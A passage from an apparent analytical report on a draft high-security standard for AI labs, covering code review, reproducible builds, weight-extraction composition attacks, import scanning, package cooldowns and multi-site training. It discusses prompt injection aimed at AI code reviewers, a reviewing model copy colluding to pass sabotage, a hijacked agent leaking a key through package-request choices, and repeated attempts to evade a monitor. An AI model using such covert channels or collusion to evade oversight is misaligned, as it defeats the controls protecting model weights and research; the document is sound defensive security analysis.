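A company could have its reviewers spend most of their time on the changes that could do the most harm. Software would first sort each change by what it touches. A new chart label might need only automated tests. A change to the training calculations might need one reviewer, and anything that reads weight files or sends data out of the enclave might need several hours of review by two specialists.

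Suppose 80 percent of the 1,500 daily changes fall into the lowest group, 15 percent into the middle and 5 percent into the highest. The middle group's 225 changes need about 11 reviewers, each checking 20 a day. The highest group's 75 changes need about 38, because each change gets two reviewers and each reviewer checks only four a day. The total falls modestly, from 75 reviewers to 49. The larger benefit is that the dangerous changes get about ten times as much reviewer time as before.

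The sorting is an obvious target for an attacker, who would try to make a harmful change look like a chart label or spread it over several harmless-looking edits made weeks apart. A company could limit this by sorting programs by what they can do rather than how they are described, and by having people read a random sample of the lowest group. He and colleagues similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

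AI models are the only reviewers that could grow in number as fast as the models writing the code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes having a model look for errors and breaches of policy before a person reads the change. The person still reviews the code but is spared the routine mistakes. Letting the model give final approval would save far more time, and general software guidance permits something close to it. Practice *PW.7* in NIST's December 2025 draft revision of its secure software development framework, *SSDF Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues), lets each organisation decide whether people, automated tools or both should check its code. However, that guidance is for software makers in general, few of whom have to plan for a billion-dollar attack.

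A second model adds less protection than a second person if both models overlook the same things. Suppose each reviewer misses 5 percent of malicious changes. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss one malicious change in 400. If they miss exactly the same changes, the second catches nothing more and one in 20 gets through.

Scientific peer review provides some evidence that AI reviewers share blind spots. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists examined reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for two human reviewers. The AI reviewers were still useful, since 81.8 percent of the points that only they raised were correct. Code may differ from scientific papers, but the result supports using models alongside people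 rather than just adding more copies of one model.

The approving model would also read text from a possible attacker. A comment in the code could contain instructions meant to persuade it that the change is safe, and Thiergart and colleagues list inputs designed to compromise AI code reviewers as one threat. Worse, the reviewer might be another copy of the model that wrote the code. If that model were trying to sabotage research, its copy might let the sabotage through. A company could use an older or less capable model as the reviewer, but that model would probably understand less of the code.

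A company can measure part of this risk by planting harmful changes and counting how many its human or model reviewers catch. It should also investigate rejected code. If it treats each rejection as an agent's ordinary mistake, an attacker can keep trying, and 69 independent attempts give about an even chance of getting past a model that catches 99 percent of attacks. A serious investigation after the first rejection may limit the attacker to one attempt.

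### Reproducible builds and formal proofs

Reviewers read source code, but the chips run the binary that a build machine makes from it. An attacker who controls that machine can add code after the review. To prevent this, a company can use reproducible builds, in which two separately managed machines build the same source with the same tools. The signing machine signs the result only if the two binaries match bit for bit. It also signs a provenance record, which names the exact source, reviewers, tools and machines.

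This saves time mainly when code changes only a little. If an agent alters one of a large program's 50 components, matching hashes show that the other 49 are the ones people have already approved, so the reviewer can concentrate on the change. Reproducible builds don't show that the source was safe, however, and both machines may use the same corrupted compiler (the program that turns source into binary). Another difficulty is that some machine-learning software compiles code while running, to suit the chip and the size of the data. To use such software inside an enclave, the company would have to produce and sign the compiled versions beforehand, and they might run somewhat more slowly.

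Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. For example, a developer might state that a program writes only to one area of memory and never produces more than 1,000 bytes of output. The developer or an AI model then writes a proof, and a small program checks every step. Whoever writes the proof does not have to be honest, because a false proof would fail the check.

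Formal verification suits machine-written code unusually well. A company could let its agents write thousands of programs with proofs attached, and people would need to examine only the checker and the list of required properties. The agents would do the slow work of writing the proofs, which has traditionally made formal verification too expensive for most software.

A proof covers only the listed properties, so a program proven to stay within its area of memory might still leak information through how long it takes to run. The proof also holds only if the compiler and the chip behave as described. Some of what reviewers look for has no precise definition. A machine can check that a program sends out no more than 1,000 bytes, but not that it avoids making the next model subtly worse, so proofs would help more against theft than against sabotage. Proving useful properties of an entire training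 system would also be very hard, so a small program with one job is a more realistic candidate.

### Sending settings instead of programs

Many experiments need no new program. The idea of reordering a model's training data can enter the enclave as a list of numbers, provided that the approved training program accepts such a list. A company could build on this by approving a small set of operations once, very carefully, and letting agents combine them through a settings file. It would work like this:

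1. The company writes and signs a program that offers, say, 50 operations, such as choosing a dataset, setting how fast the model learns, or recording the activity of one layer.
2. An agent outside describes its experiment in a file that names operations and gives values for them.
3. A checking program at the boundary rejects any unknown operation or any value outside the permitted range.
4. The signed program in the enclave runs the experiment and returns a result of limited size.

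The draft does not discuss this arrangement, but the rules seem to allow it, since under the draft the boundary would carry requests to software in the enclave as well as new code. If 90 percent of the 1,500 daily changes could take this form, people would have to review only the other 150, which eight reviewers could do at 20 a day each. The company could use the time saved to make reviews much slower and better. Of these measures, this one probably offers the best trade-off between security and speed.

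An approved tool of this kind could have let Claude test settings on the crashing training jobs at Anthropic without a signature for each attempt. But an obscure debugging flag caused the crashes, and that is the kind of option that whoever drew up the list of settings might have left out.

Researchers will keep asking for operations that are not on the list, and the easiest way to satisfy them is to make the settings more flexible. But if the settings file can say "repeat this step until the score improves" or "do this only if that happens", it is turning into a programming language, and agents would again be writing unreviewed programs, this time in the settings file. The company would need somebody with the authority to refuse new features, even though refusing would be unpopular.

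A settings file can do harm even without such features. An agent could choose training data that makes the next model worse while keeping every value within its permitted range. The file might also exploit a flaw in the program that reads it. A simple format with fixed fields makes this harder, and the checking program is small enough that formal verification is realistic.

### When approved operations combine

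A reviewer might approve two operations for studying a model's weights, one that selects a group of weights and one that returns a group's average. Neither would reveal much if the groups contained millions of weights. But the average of a group with only one weight is the weight itself, so somebody could copy the whole model by selecting one weight at a time.

The company could require a minimum group size, but somebody could still ask for the average of a large group, ask again with one member removed, and work out that member's number from the two averages. Each request would be acceptable by itself. The cap on outgoing data would still slow the theft, but the approval process would not have prevented it.

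Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and worry about it mainly inside the enclave's machines. An accelerator usually gets its operations one after another from an ordinary computer called the host, which the draft assumes an attacker may have taken over. If the accelerator accepts only signed operations, the attacker can't introduce a new one. But they can still choose the order of the approved operations and the data each receives, so they may be able to move weights from the chip's protected memory to the host.

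Checking every combination in advance is impossible for any sizeable set of operations. With 50 operations, there are more than 300 million different sequences of five, even without considering the data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to restrict the combinations instead.

In the first, the accelerator's firmware, its built-in control software, enforces an approved sequence. It might allow the chip to decrypt the weights internally, run the model's layers in order, encrypt the answer and only then release it. The firmware rejects any request from the host that departs from this sequence. The accelerator can also issue a cryptographically signed statement of what it is running, which another machine can check before sending it any sensitive data.

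The company then has to approve sequences as well as programs. That should be manageable for answering requests, because the steps are much the same each time. Training is more complicated, since a long run may stop after a hardware fault, return to an earlier checkpoint or skip damaged data, and the approved list has to include each of these paths. In research, the purpose of an experiment may be to test a different order of steps. The company would also have to limit the inputs and the number of repetitions, as the example with averages shows.

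The second approach uses fused kernels. A kernel is a program that runs on an accelerator, and fusing combines several operations into one kernel. The host can start the kernel and collect the final output, but it cannot intervene between operations or request intermediate results. The company has to verify that the fused kernel leaks nothing, either alone or in combination with the other kernels it allows. The main attraction is that the company could use fused kernels without waiting for chip makers to add new features, though Thiergart and colleagues warn that this may make the company's own software more complicated.

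Changing one operation means verifying the whole fused kernel again, so this approach also suits work that rarely changes. It suits interpretability especially badly, because fusing hides the intermediate results those researchers want to see. They would need special kernels that measure something inside the model and release only a small summary. The draft lists as an open question whether either approach is feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability.

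### What current chips can check

Accelerators on sale today do not meet the draft's requirements. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect its own memory and check its own code even when an attacker controls the host. They report that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, both functions depend on a trusted execution environment, a protected area in the host's main processor that the rest of the computer is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A flaw in that processor could therefore expose the weights on the accelerator. Current commercial products also come with no security guarantees against physical attacks, and they have nothing that prevents composition attacks.

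An Anthropic white paper on confidential inference (running a model so that even the machine's operator can't read the data or the weights) distinguishes the same two designs. In the first, the accelerator has its own protected environment. In the second, the system extends one from the main processor to the accelerator. The SL5 draft requires the first. Thiergart and colleagues cite Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, as evidence that this is possible. Ascend-CC does not have to trust the main processor and checks the sequence of tasks in firmware, but it is still a long way from tens of thousands of working chips.

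Shared rules for checking such chips are also at an early stage. The *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a public review draft from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, covers how machines can keep proving what they are running. Its section on accelerators is marked "informative", which in standards normally means background rather than requirements.

An AI company has to request these features years in advance, as with encrypted links between chips. When the chips arrive, it would test a sample to confirm that they reject unsigned code and keep the host out of protected memory. It would still depend on the manufacturer, because the firmware does the checking and the accelerators accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. If the approved task sequences were part of the firmware, the company would need the manufacturer's signature for every new one. A workable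 design for research would have to let the company sign its own sequences.

A company that builds an enclave before such chips exist can still require signatures for everything on the host and run as little software there as possible. But an attacker who took over the host might be able to read the weights from the accelerators. Only the cap on outgoing data and the guards at the door could then stop the attacker from taking the weights out.

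## How do software, data and security fixes get in?

An air-gapped research network still needs regular deliveries from outside. Researchers and agents need new packages, datasets and papers, and administrators need drivers, firmware, security fixes and up-to-date lists of known malware.

Any delivery could carry an attack, so the company has to decide how closely to inspect each one and how long to hold it. Waiting a few days would have stopped most of the poisoned packages that made news in 2026. But it leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, and it does little against an attack written for one particular network.

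### From a public website to the internal mirror

Suppose an agent on the SL5 Network needs a package that the company doesn't have. Thiergart and colleagues set the rules for incoming data mainly in three controls, AC-4, AC-4(9) and AC-4(15), and leave the choice of equipment to the company. A workable route would look like this:

1. The agent's request reaches a person or machine with internet access.
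2. That machine downloads the package, and everything the package depends on, into a staging area. AC-4 requires the staging area to be physically separate from the internal systems.
3. Automated scanners check the files for ordinary malware and, under AC-4(15), for content meant to corrupt or hijack AI models.
4. Files that pass are free to go in. Files that the scanners flag or can't process stay in quarantine until a person rules on them, as AC-4(9) requires.
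5. The cleared files cross to the SL5 Network on a disk or through a data diode.
6. They arrive on an internal mirror, a server that stores copies of outside packages and answers install commands as the public site would.

Code bound for a Weight Enclave then needs separate testing and signing.

The draft is slightly inconsistent about step 4. In its overview, all external data must wait for both automated detection and human review, but the detailed rules require people to review only what the scanners hold back. Reviewers may check just a sample of that data if the sample is large enough to show whether the scanners work.

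NIST's text for AC-4 mentions hardware that enforces one-way flow (a data diode), but Thiergart and colleagues don't require one. An ordinary download doesn't work across a diode, because the receiving computer can't confirm what has arrived or request missing data. The sender has to repeat the data or add error-correcting information, and the receiver then checks each file's hash. Disks don't need these steps and keep the network strictly air-gapped, but they bring back the risks of removable media.

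The diode also blocks the agent's request in step 1, so requests need a separate way out. A list of wanted packages reveals something about the company's research, and it can carry a hidden message. Choosing one name from a catalogue of 500,000 conveys about 19 bits, so a hijacked agent could pass a 256-bit encryption key to someone watching the downloads in 14 requests. The weights are far too large to leave this way, since 1,000 requests a day would carry only about 2.4 kilobytes. A company could have a person approve requests, or stock the mirror with enough packages that agents rarely need to request more.

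### What the scanners have to find

AC-4(15) covers text, images, video, audio, code and structured data, whatever the company plans to do with them. The scanners must look for three kinds of attack on AI models:

- poisoned training data, which teaches a model some hidden bad behaviour
- jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions
- adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misreads them

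Thiergart and colleagues treat all of these as malicious code, so they apply the usual duties to raise alerts and keep the detectors up to date. They want stricter thresholds for training data and for the code that runs the company's infrastructure.

Malicious instructions in a document are hard to detect because they are written in ordinary language. "Delete the failed runs before reporting the results" could be an attack on an agent or a real instruction in a badly run laboratory's manual. Poisoned training data can be even harder to detect because every document can look normal on its own. The effect appears only after training, and perhaps only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. An attacker who has a copy of the detector, or of a similar one, can also keep rewording the text until it passes.

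For these reasons, Thiergart and colleagues call robust detection an open research problem and require companies to invest in solving it. The two surveys they cite date from 2018, before today's language models. Thiergart and colleagues also list how to test or certify a detector as an open question, so a company that buys one has no agreed way to tell whether it would stop a state.

False alarms are a particular nuisance for an AI laboratory. A safety researcher may want to import a collection of 10,000 known jailbreaks, all of which a good detector should flag. Papers about jailbreaks could be flagged too, because they quote them. Since the rule applies regardless of intended use, someone would have to clear this material by hand.

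How much work a false alarm creates depends on what the scanner has held back. Suppose 30,000 agents each request 20 new documents a day. If the scanner flags 1 percent of the 600,000 documents and a person needs five minutes to review each one, the company needs 63 reviewers on duty every day. At 0.1 percent it needs seven, but a less sensitive scanner probably misses more attacks. Training data is easier to handle, even though there is far more of it. If the scanner flags 10 million documents out of 10 billion, the company can check a sample and discard the rest, because it doesn't need any particular document.

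Scanning can also miss malicious software. Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers* describes eight malicious packages on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages. Each wave of the attack split its harmful code between two packages from separate accounts. The code was encrypted, and the key was the name of a module that a real project would usually have loaded already. When a scanner ran the package by itself, that module was missing, so the code stayed encrypted and went undetected. The security firm Island, which found the campaign, recommends testing packages with common libraries loaded. A company could go further and test them in a copy of its internal environment, though the attacker may have chosen a module that the copy lacks.

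The scanners are also imported software, so they can be compromised too. In March 2026, attackers published poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a package that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran as part of its release process. The staging area where scanners run therefore needs its own protection, and it should hold no passwords or keys useful elsewhere.

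Thiergart and colleagues want companies to record which version of a detector screened which data, so they can rescan the data when detectors improve. If a later scan finds a bad package, the company can remove it and rebuild the affected machines. Poisoned text that a model has already learned from is much harder to remove, and the company might have to retrain the model from an earlier checkpoint.

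### What a waiting period would have caught

Since scanning is unreliable, a company can also wait for others to find problems in a new package version before installing it. Programmers call this a dependency cooldown. Their tools ignore any version that is less than, say, three days old.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the times for the March attack on LiteLLM. The first report of malware came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the package after 2 hours 32 minutes. By then people and automated systems had downloaded it more than 119,000 times. (LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI did the blocking and its timeline is more detailed.)

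An internal mirror that copied new releases once a day, at a random time, would have had about an 11 percent chance of copying the poisoned version. One that updated every hour would certainly have copied it. A mirror that copied the package would have kept it after PyPI withdrew it, because news of the withdrawal also has to cross the air gap. A company should therefore make a daily list of withdrawn packages one of the first things it arranges to import.

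LiteLLM was attacked again in October, and the bad version was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). In November, Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, was also attacked. PyPI took 31 minutes to block the first poisoned version and about eight minutes to remove the second, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026).

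Other attacks lasted far longer. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), a review for Google, describes how, from June to December 2025, attackers controlled the servers that delivered updates for the text editor Notepad++. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports on eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023 on npm, JavaScript's equivalent of PyPI.

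| Attack | Time until removal or public exposure | Would a three-day wait have kept it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Framework, November 2026 | 31 minutes, then about 8 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| axios (a JavaScript package), March 2026 | Under 3 hours | Yes |
| telnyx (a Python package), 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
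| The encrypted PyPI packages, from September 2026 | Up to about 10 weeks | No, for the older ones |
| Notepad++ updates, 2025 | About 6 months | No |
| The eight npm packages, from August 2023 | Up to about 3 years | Probably not |

A waiting period of even one day would have stopped the five fast attacks. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites a count by William Woodruff, an early advocate of waiting periods, in which eight of ten attacks had a window of less than a week. Such counts include only attacks that somebody found, and any still undiscovered would lower the share with windows that short.

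In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that people who wait to install a package depend on others to install it first. This is less of a problem when specialists find the malware, as when three security companies caught the Agent Framework attack. But PyPI received 13 reports from worried users during the March attack on LiteLLM, so early users still help detect attacks.

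The objection points to a more serious weakness for an AI company. If malicious code activates only on the company's own network, no outsider will ever notice it, however long the company waits. Vanderlee and Carrera found that the few known attacks on vendors' own code or update systems were mostly espionage with deliberately narrow targets. In one, attackers tampered with the installers of the program DAEMON Tools, surveyed the computers that ran them and sent further malware only to those that interested them.

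An air gap offers some protection against the fast, noisy attacks even without a wait. The Agent Framework malware collected passwords and sent them to a public web address, which it could not have reached from the SL5 Network. But sabotage does not require an outbound connection, and neither does the first stage of a longer operation to steal the weights. A wait of three to seven days mostly stops criminals, but it is still worthwhile for routine updates because it has little downside.

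The company also has to count the waiting period from the right moment. Nesbitt notes that one popular update tool dates some releases by when the developer labelled the code. A version labelled 100 days ago but published yesterday would pass a seven-day wait. The company can avoid this by counting from when a file first reaches its own staging area.

### Security fixes that can't wait

insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, argues that waiting is not free, because fixes for bugs and security flaws arrive late as well. PyPI accepts this and advises developers to keep scanning for known flaws so that security updates don't have to wait. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, let such updates skip the waiting period by default.

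An isolated company can afford to delay some fixes that a connected one can't. If a flaw lets anybody on the internet take over a server, an attacker still has to reach that server, and the air gap prevents a direct attempt. Other flaws become more urgent under isolation:

- The machines in the staging area are exposed to the internet and open hostile files all day. The company should patch them at once and regularly rebuild them from a clean copy.
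- Programs inside that read imported files, such as image decoders and document viewers, can run into an attack that the scanners missed.
- The software that separates the confined environments from the rest of the network has to hold back thousands of programs that nobody has reviewed. An agent's program, or malware in a package it installed, could use a known flaw there to break out.

Suppose a fix for the confined environments comes out on Monday morning. With a three-day wait and a day of screening, it reaches the network on Friday. During those four days, any program in a confined environment could try to exploit the flaw that the fix made public. The company could shut the environments down in the meantime, but that would stop most of its agents' experiments.

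An attacker may try to use the fast route by presenting a poisoned release as an urgent fix. To guard against this, a company could skip the wait only if somebody other than the package's maintainer has issued a warning about the old version. Similarly, according to Nesbitt, the package manager for the Elixir programming language automatically lifts the wait if the version in use has a published security warning or its maintainers have withdrawn it.

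Reviewers can check a real fix quickly by comparing it with the previous version, since it often changes only a few lines. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) explains that both poisoned versions of Agent Framework installed a startup file, which Python runs whenever it starts, even if nobody uses the package. The October version of LiteLLM and one of the two March versions did the same. A rule that holds back any update with a new startup file would have caught all four, but it would have missed the other March version, which hid its malware in one of LiteLLM's ordinary program files. Some legitimate packages also use startup files, so a person would have to review each update the rule held back.

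Firmware is harder to check because companies usually can't read its source code. They can confirm the manufacturer's signature, try the update on a few machines and watch for anything odd. None of this would reveal a flaw planted by someone at the manufacturer.

### Which packages to bring in

A company could copy the whole of PyPI to its internal mirror. Agents could then get nearly every package they wanted without sending requests outside the company's network. But the mirror would also contain any undetected malware on PyPI. PyPI gains 700 to 800 new projects a day, and the number of malicious open-source packages that researchers identified rose by 1,444 percent from 2024 to 2025, according to figures that Vanderlee and Carrera cite.

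Agents make a full mirror riskier because they choose packages themselves. Vanderlee and Carrera mention a case where a coding agent helped add a malicious package, reportedly uploaded by North Koreans, to a legitimate cryptocurrency project.

With a curated set, someone at the company approves each package, and often each version. Linux distributions have long worked roughly like this. Nesbitt explains that a new version of a Debian package normally spends two to ten days in an "unstable" collection before it moves to the next one, and that the stable collection has a separate release process. A curated set for AI research would have to change much faster, and an agent that needed something outside the set would still have to file a request and wait.

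The two approaches fit different parts of the SL5 Network. A large mirror with a one-week wait could serve the confined environments, where a bad package has few privileges. A small curated set could serve the offices and the systems that run the network, and an even smaller set could serve the Weight Enclaves. The company would have to stop packages from spreading from the large mirror into the smaller sets, for instance when a researcher turns a successful experiment into permanent code.

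Building packages from source would have stopped the March attack on LiteLLM, because the attackers uploaded their versions straight to PyPI and never touched the public source code. In the more thorough October attack, the attackers used the accounts of three LiteLLM engineers, one to change the release process, a second to approve the release and a third to delete the records. Requiring two people to approve each release gives no protection if the attacker controls both accounts.

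The engineer from India's space agency came to trust source builds more than ready-made binaries. In *What Air-Gapped Systems Taught Me About Software Supply-Chain Trust*, the engineer stresses that source builds are not automatically safer, but they make the compilation steps and linked libraries visible. They also take work, and some of the team's builds succeeded on one system but failed silently on another that was almost identical. It takes less work to compare the published package with the public source before installing it. LiteLLM made this comparison for its earlier releases after the March attack, and a staging area could do it automatically for packages that don't need compiling.

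A company can also reduce the number of packages it needs. Programs often import a large package for one or two functions, and an agent could write those functions in an afternoon. LiteLLM reached many systems only because another package depended on it. NIST's control SA-20 covers custom replacements for critical components, and Thiergart and colleagues apply it where the supply-chain risk is unacceptable. They ask the company to keep the source code, build scripts and tests so that it can maintain the replacement.

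Each replacement removes a recurring import, but the company then has to find and fix its own bugs, without thousands of outside users to report them. That trade makes sense for a small package that formats dates, but much less for encryption, where mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice, or for a package with a million lines of code.

For papers and web pages, the company can keep an offline copy of part of the web and let its agents search it. An agent's searches then reveal nothing to outsiders. The copy is also easier to screen than the live web, because a live site can show a scanner one page and an agent another, while a stored page stays the same. If a page later turns out to contain hidden instructions, the company can look up which agents read it.

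Screening would cause most of the delay for new papers, since a diode running at a gigabit per second could carry a thousand 2-megabyte papers in about 16 seconds. An offline copy can't replace websites that compute an answer on request, such as a live database or another company's AI model. Agents would have to do without those or ask a person outside to run the query.

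## Can training be spread over several isolated sites?

A Weight Enclave has to fit inside one facility, but the largest training runs may soon need more electricity than one facility can easily get. Companies on ordinary networks can train one model across several linked data centres. The SL5 Standard forbids such links between enclaves. It allows couriers to carry encrypted disks between them instead, but this is probably too slow for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It may be fast enough for some later stages.

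### Why companies train across sites

The main reason to spread training over several sites is power. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the largest training runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households. It cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, while Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives a projection of 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. In the US, a request to connect a load of 200 megawatts or more to the grid takes over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt. However, some existing gas plants have a few hundred megawatts to spare, enough for a smaller data centre next door.

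Chip supply is another reason to use several sites. Douillard notes in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), an account of Google's research, that new generations of chips don't arrive everywhere at once. A company's computing power therefore ends up scattered.

Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and that Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres, according to an analyst quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. The analyst's firm, SemiAnalysis, describes groups of Google campuses in Ohio and in Iowa and Nebraska that Google could link to train one model with several gigawatts of power.

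In the simplest arrangement, each site holds a full copy of the model and uses its own share of the data to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each weight. The sites average their gradients, make the same adjustment and move on to the next batch. Because a gradient has one number for every weight, each exchange is roughly as large as the model.

Epoch AI calculated what it would take to train a model with 72 trillion weights across 23 sites that exchange gradients every five seconds. Each link would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. Security is therefore a bigger obstacle than network cost for an isolated company.

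### What may pass between enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues allow a company to have several Weight Enclaves in different places but not to connect them directly over a network. Transfers too large for the cap on outgoing data must travel on encrypted physical media, such as disks, with "appropriate physical safeguards", which the draft does not specify.

An update to a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, is 2 terabytes. Sending one update at 0.15 megabytes per second, the reduced cap in the earlier example of 30,000 agents, would take 154 days, so a courier is the only practical option.

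The rule's effect on training depends partly on what counts as a facility, which the draft does not define. The word most naturally means one building. But the draft also requires specially protected cabling for enclave traffic that leaves a secure area, including encrypted connections between buildings. This requirement may cover only an enclave's connection to nearby offices, or it may imply that one enclave can occupy several buildings on a campus. If an enclave can span buildings, a company could still train as Google did with Gemini 2.5.

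The looser rule for the wider SL5 Network allows links between sites if they pass through encryptors, devices that scramble everything leaving a site. Each link needs at least two encryptors in series, from different manufacturers, so that the data stays encrypted if one has a flaw. A company could therefore train a less capable model across several sites, as long as it had not designated that model as covered.

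The extra equipment makes the links somewhat less reliable. With two encryptors at each end, four devices have to work at once. If each is available 99.9 percent of the time, the link is down for about 35 hours a year. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question how to arrange backups for encryptors that cut the connection when they fail.

### A daily courier, counted in training steps

If two enclaves each train a copy of the trillion-weight model and swap 2-terabyte updates once a day, the traffic averages 23 megabytes per second, about 150 times the reduced cap. A van full of disks could carry far more.

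The difficulty is the wait between deliveries from one site to the other. In each training step, the model processes one batch of data and adjusts its weights. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a step takes 20 seconds for a model with 671 billion weights. With one delivery a day, each copy of such a model would run 4,320 steps without learning anything from the other.

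Transporting the disks also takes time. If the chips stop during the trip, a six-hour journey after every 24 hours of training leaves them idle for a fifth of the time. If they keep training, each update is out of date when it arrives because the model has since changed.

Enclaves a short drive apart could exchange disks more often, for example every three hours, which would mean 540 steps between updates. Three hours is plausible because reading 2 terabytes at 2 gigabytes per second takes about 17 minutes, and writing the data at the other end takes about as long. But sites that close together may depend on the same local power supply, which would remove much of the reason for having two.

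### How long training copies can go without an exchange

Researchers have studied infrequent exchanges for years, mainly to save network capacity. Much of the recent work builds on Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, whose title is short for "distributed low-communication". The method works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for a set number of steps.
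3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights, and the sites average these differences.
4. They use the average to update the starting weights, carrying over some of the direction of earlier updates, and all continue from the result.

For *M* sites, the average in step 3 is:

average difference = (1/*M*) × sum over all sites of (starting weights − site's new weights)

If the sites exchange updates every 500 steps instead of every step, the traffic between them falls 500-fold. But their copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and the average of very different copies may be worse than any of them.

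The table compares the tested intervals with the daily courier's. It includes INTELLECT-1, a model that contributors trained over the internet (Epoch AI, *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, 2025), and a newer Google method (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026). Loss and perplexity both measure how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, but a 1 percent change in one does not equal a 1 percent change in the other.

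| Training run | Weights | Steps between exchanges | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues, 2023 | 150 million | 500 | Perplexity 15.02, compared with 15.30 when exchanging every step |
| The same study, longer interval | 150 million | 1,000 | Perplexity 2.9% higher than with 50 steps |
| Charles and colleagues, 2025 | 10 billion | 30 | Loss 0.19% lower with two copies, 0.29% higher with four |
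| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 100 | Similar to a model trained with similar computing power |
| *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026 | Up to 9 billion | 24 for each part of the model | About the same benchmark results as ordinary training |
| Daily courier | 1 trillion | 4,320 | Unknown |

In 2023, Douillard and colleagues tried intervals of up to 2,000 steps between exchanges, less than half the courier's interval. They settled on 500 because more frequent exchanges brought little further benefit. The gap is even wider in hours, since the contributors to INTELLECT-1 trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, and sites relying on a daily courier would do so for nearly 40 times as long.

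Some of the evidence favours using a courier. Charles and colleagues tested intervals of up to 300 steps between synchronisations and found that longer ones increased the loss, but less so for larger models. A trillion-weight model might therefore cope with an interval that would badly damage a small one. Having few sites also helps. At 2.4 billion weights, training with two copies did slightly better than ordinary training, while training with eight had a 1.1 percent higher loss. Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight reduces quality as much as losing a third of the computing power.

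Few results exist for much larger models. The company 0G describes a test of DiLoCoX, a related method, on a model with 107 billion weights. The loss was 7.7 percent higher than with full synchronisation. The run lasted 4,000 steps, fewer than the courier's model would take between two deliveries.

Newer versions of the method mostly address problems other than infrequent exchange. The 2026 Google method divides the model into 24 parts and exchanges one at every step, so it needs little bandwidth but a constant connection. Douillard reports that Google used it to train a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies the interval between exchanges during training. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies agree only approximately, which could suit enclaves that swap disks with one neighbour rather than every other site.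 Neither paper shows that a model can train well with one exchange a day.

Low-communication training also exceeds the outbound cap. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, training the 671-billion-weight model with 300 steps between exchanges required 1.7 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy even half the time. This bandwidth is about 1,400 times the reduced cap.

A company could test the courier's interval cheaply by delaying the exchanges on a network it already has. A 10-billion-weight model takes about 0.8 seconds per step, so 4,320 steps would take under an hour. A model of this size would probably lose more quality than a larger one, so a small loss would be encouraging.

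### Why reinforcement learning can wait longer

Reinforcement learning may involve far fewer updates per day than pre-training, because the model has to write many answers before each one. If one update takes 20 minutes, there are 72 in a day.

This makes the standard's suggestion more plausible. Thiergart and colleagues mention, as a speculative example, reinforcement learning at several enclaves that exchange gradients once a day on physical media. At 72 steps a day, that interval would be well within the range researchers have tested for pre-training. Those results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, and the draft cites no experiment with this setup.

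Another option is to update the weights in one enclave and use the others only to write answers. Writing the answers often takes most of the computing power. For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model, the machines that wrote answers used four times as much computing power as those that updated the weights, according to Epoch AI. The answers can also come from a slightly outdated copy of the model, often two to five updates behind.

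With a daily courier and an update every 20 minutes, a copy sent out yesterday would already be 72 updates behind. To keep the lag within five updates, the company would have to spend nearly five hours on each one, learning from a very large number of answers at a time. The answers would probably need to travel by disk as well, because ten million answers of 5,000 tokens each come to about 200 gigabytes, which would take 15 days to send at the reduced cap.

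Distance matters least for work that uses a finished model. An enclave that runs a finished model to answer agents' requests or generate training data for the next one needs one delivery of weights per version, and a delay of a day or two would hardly matter.

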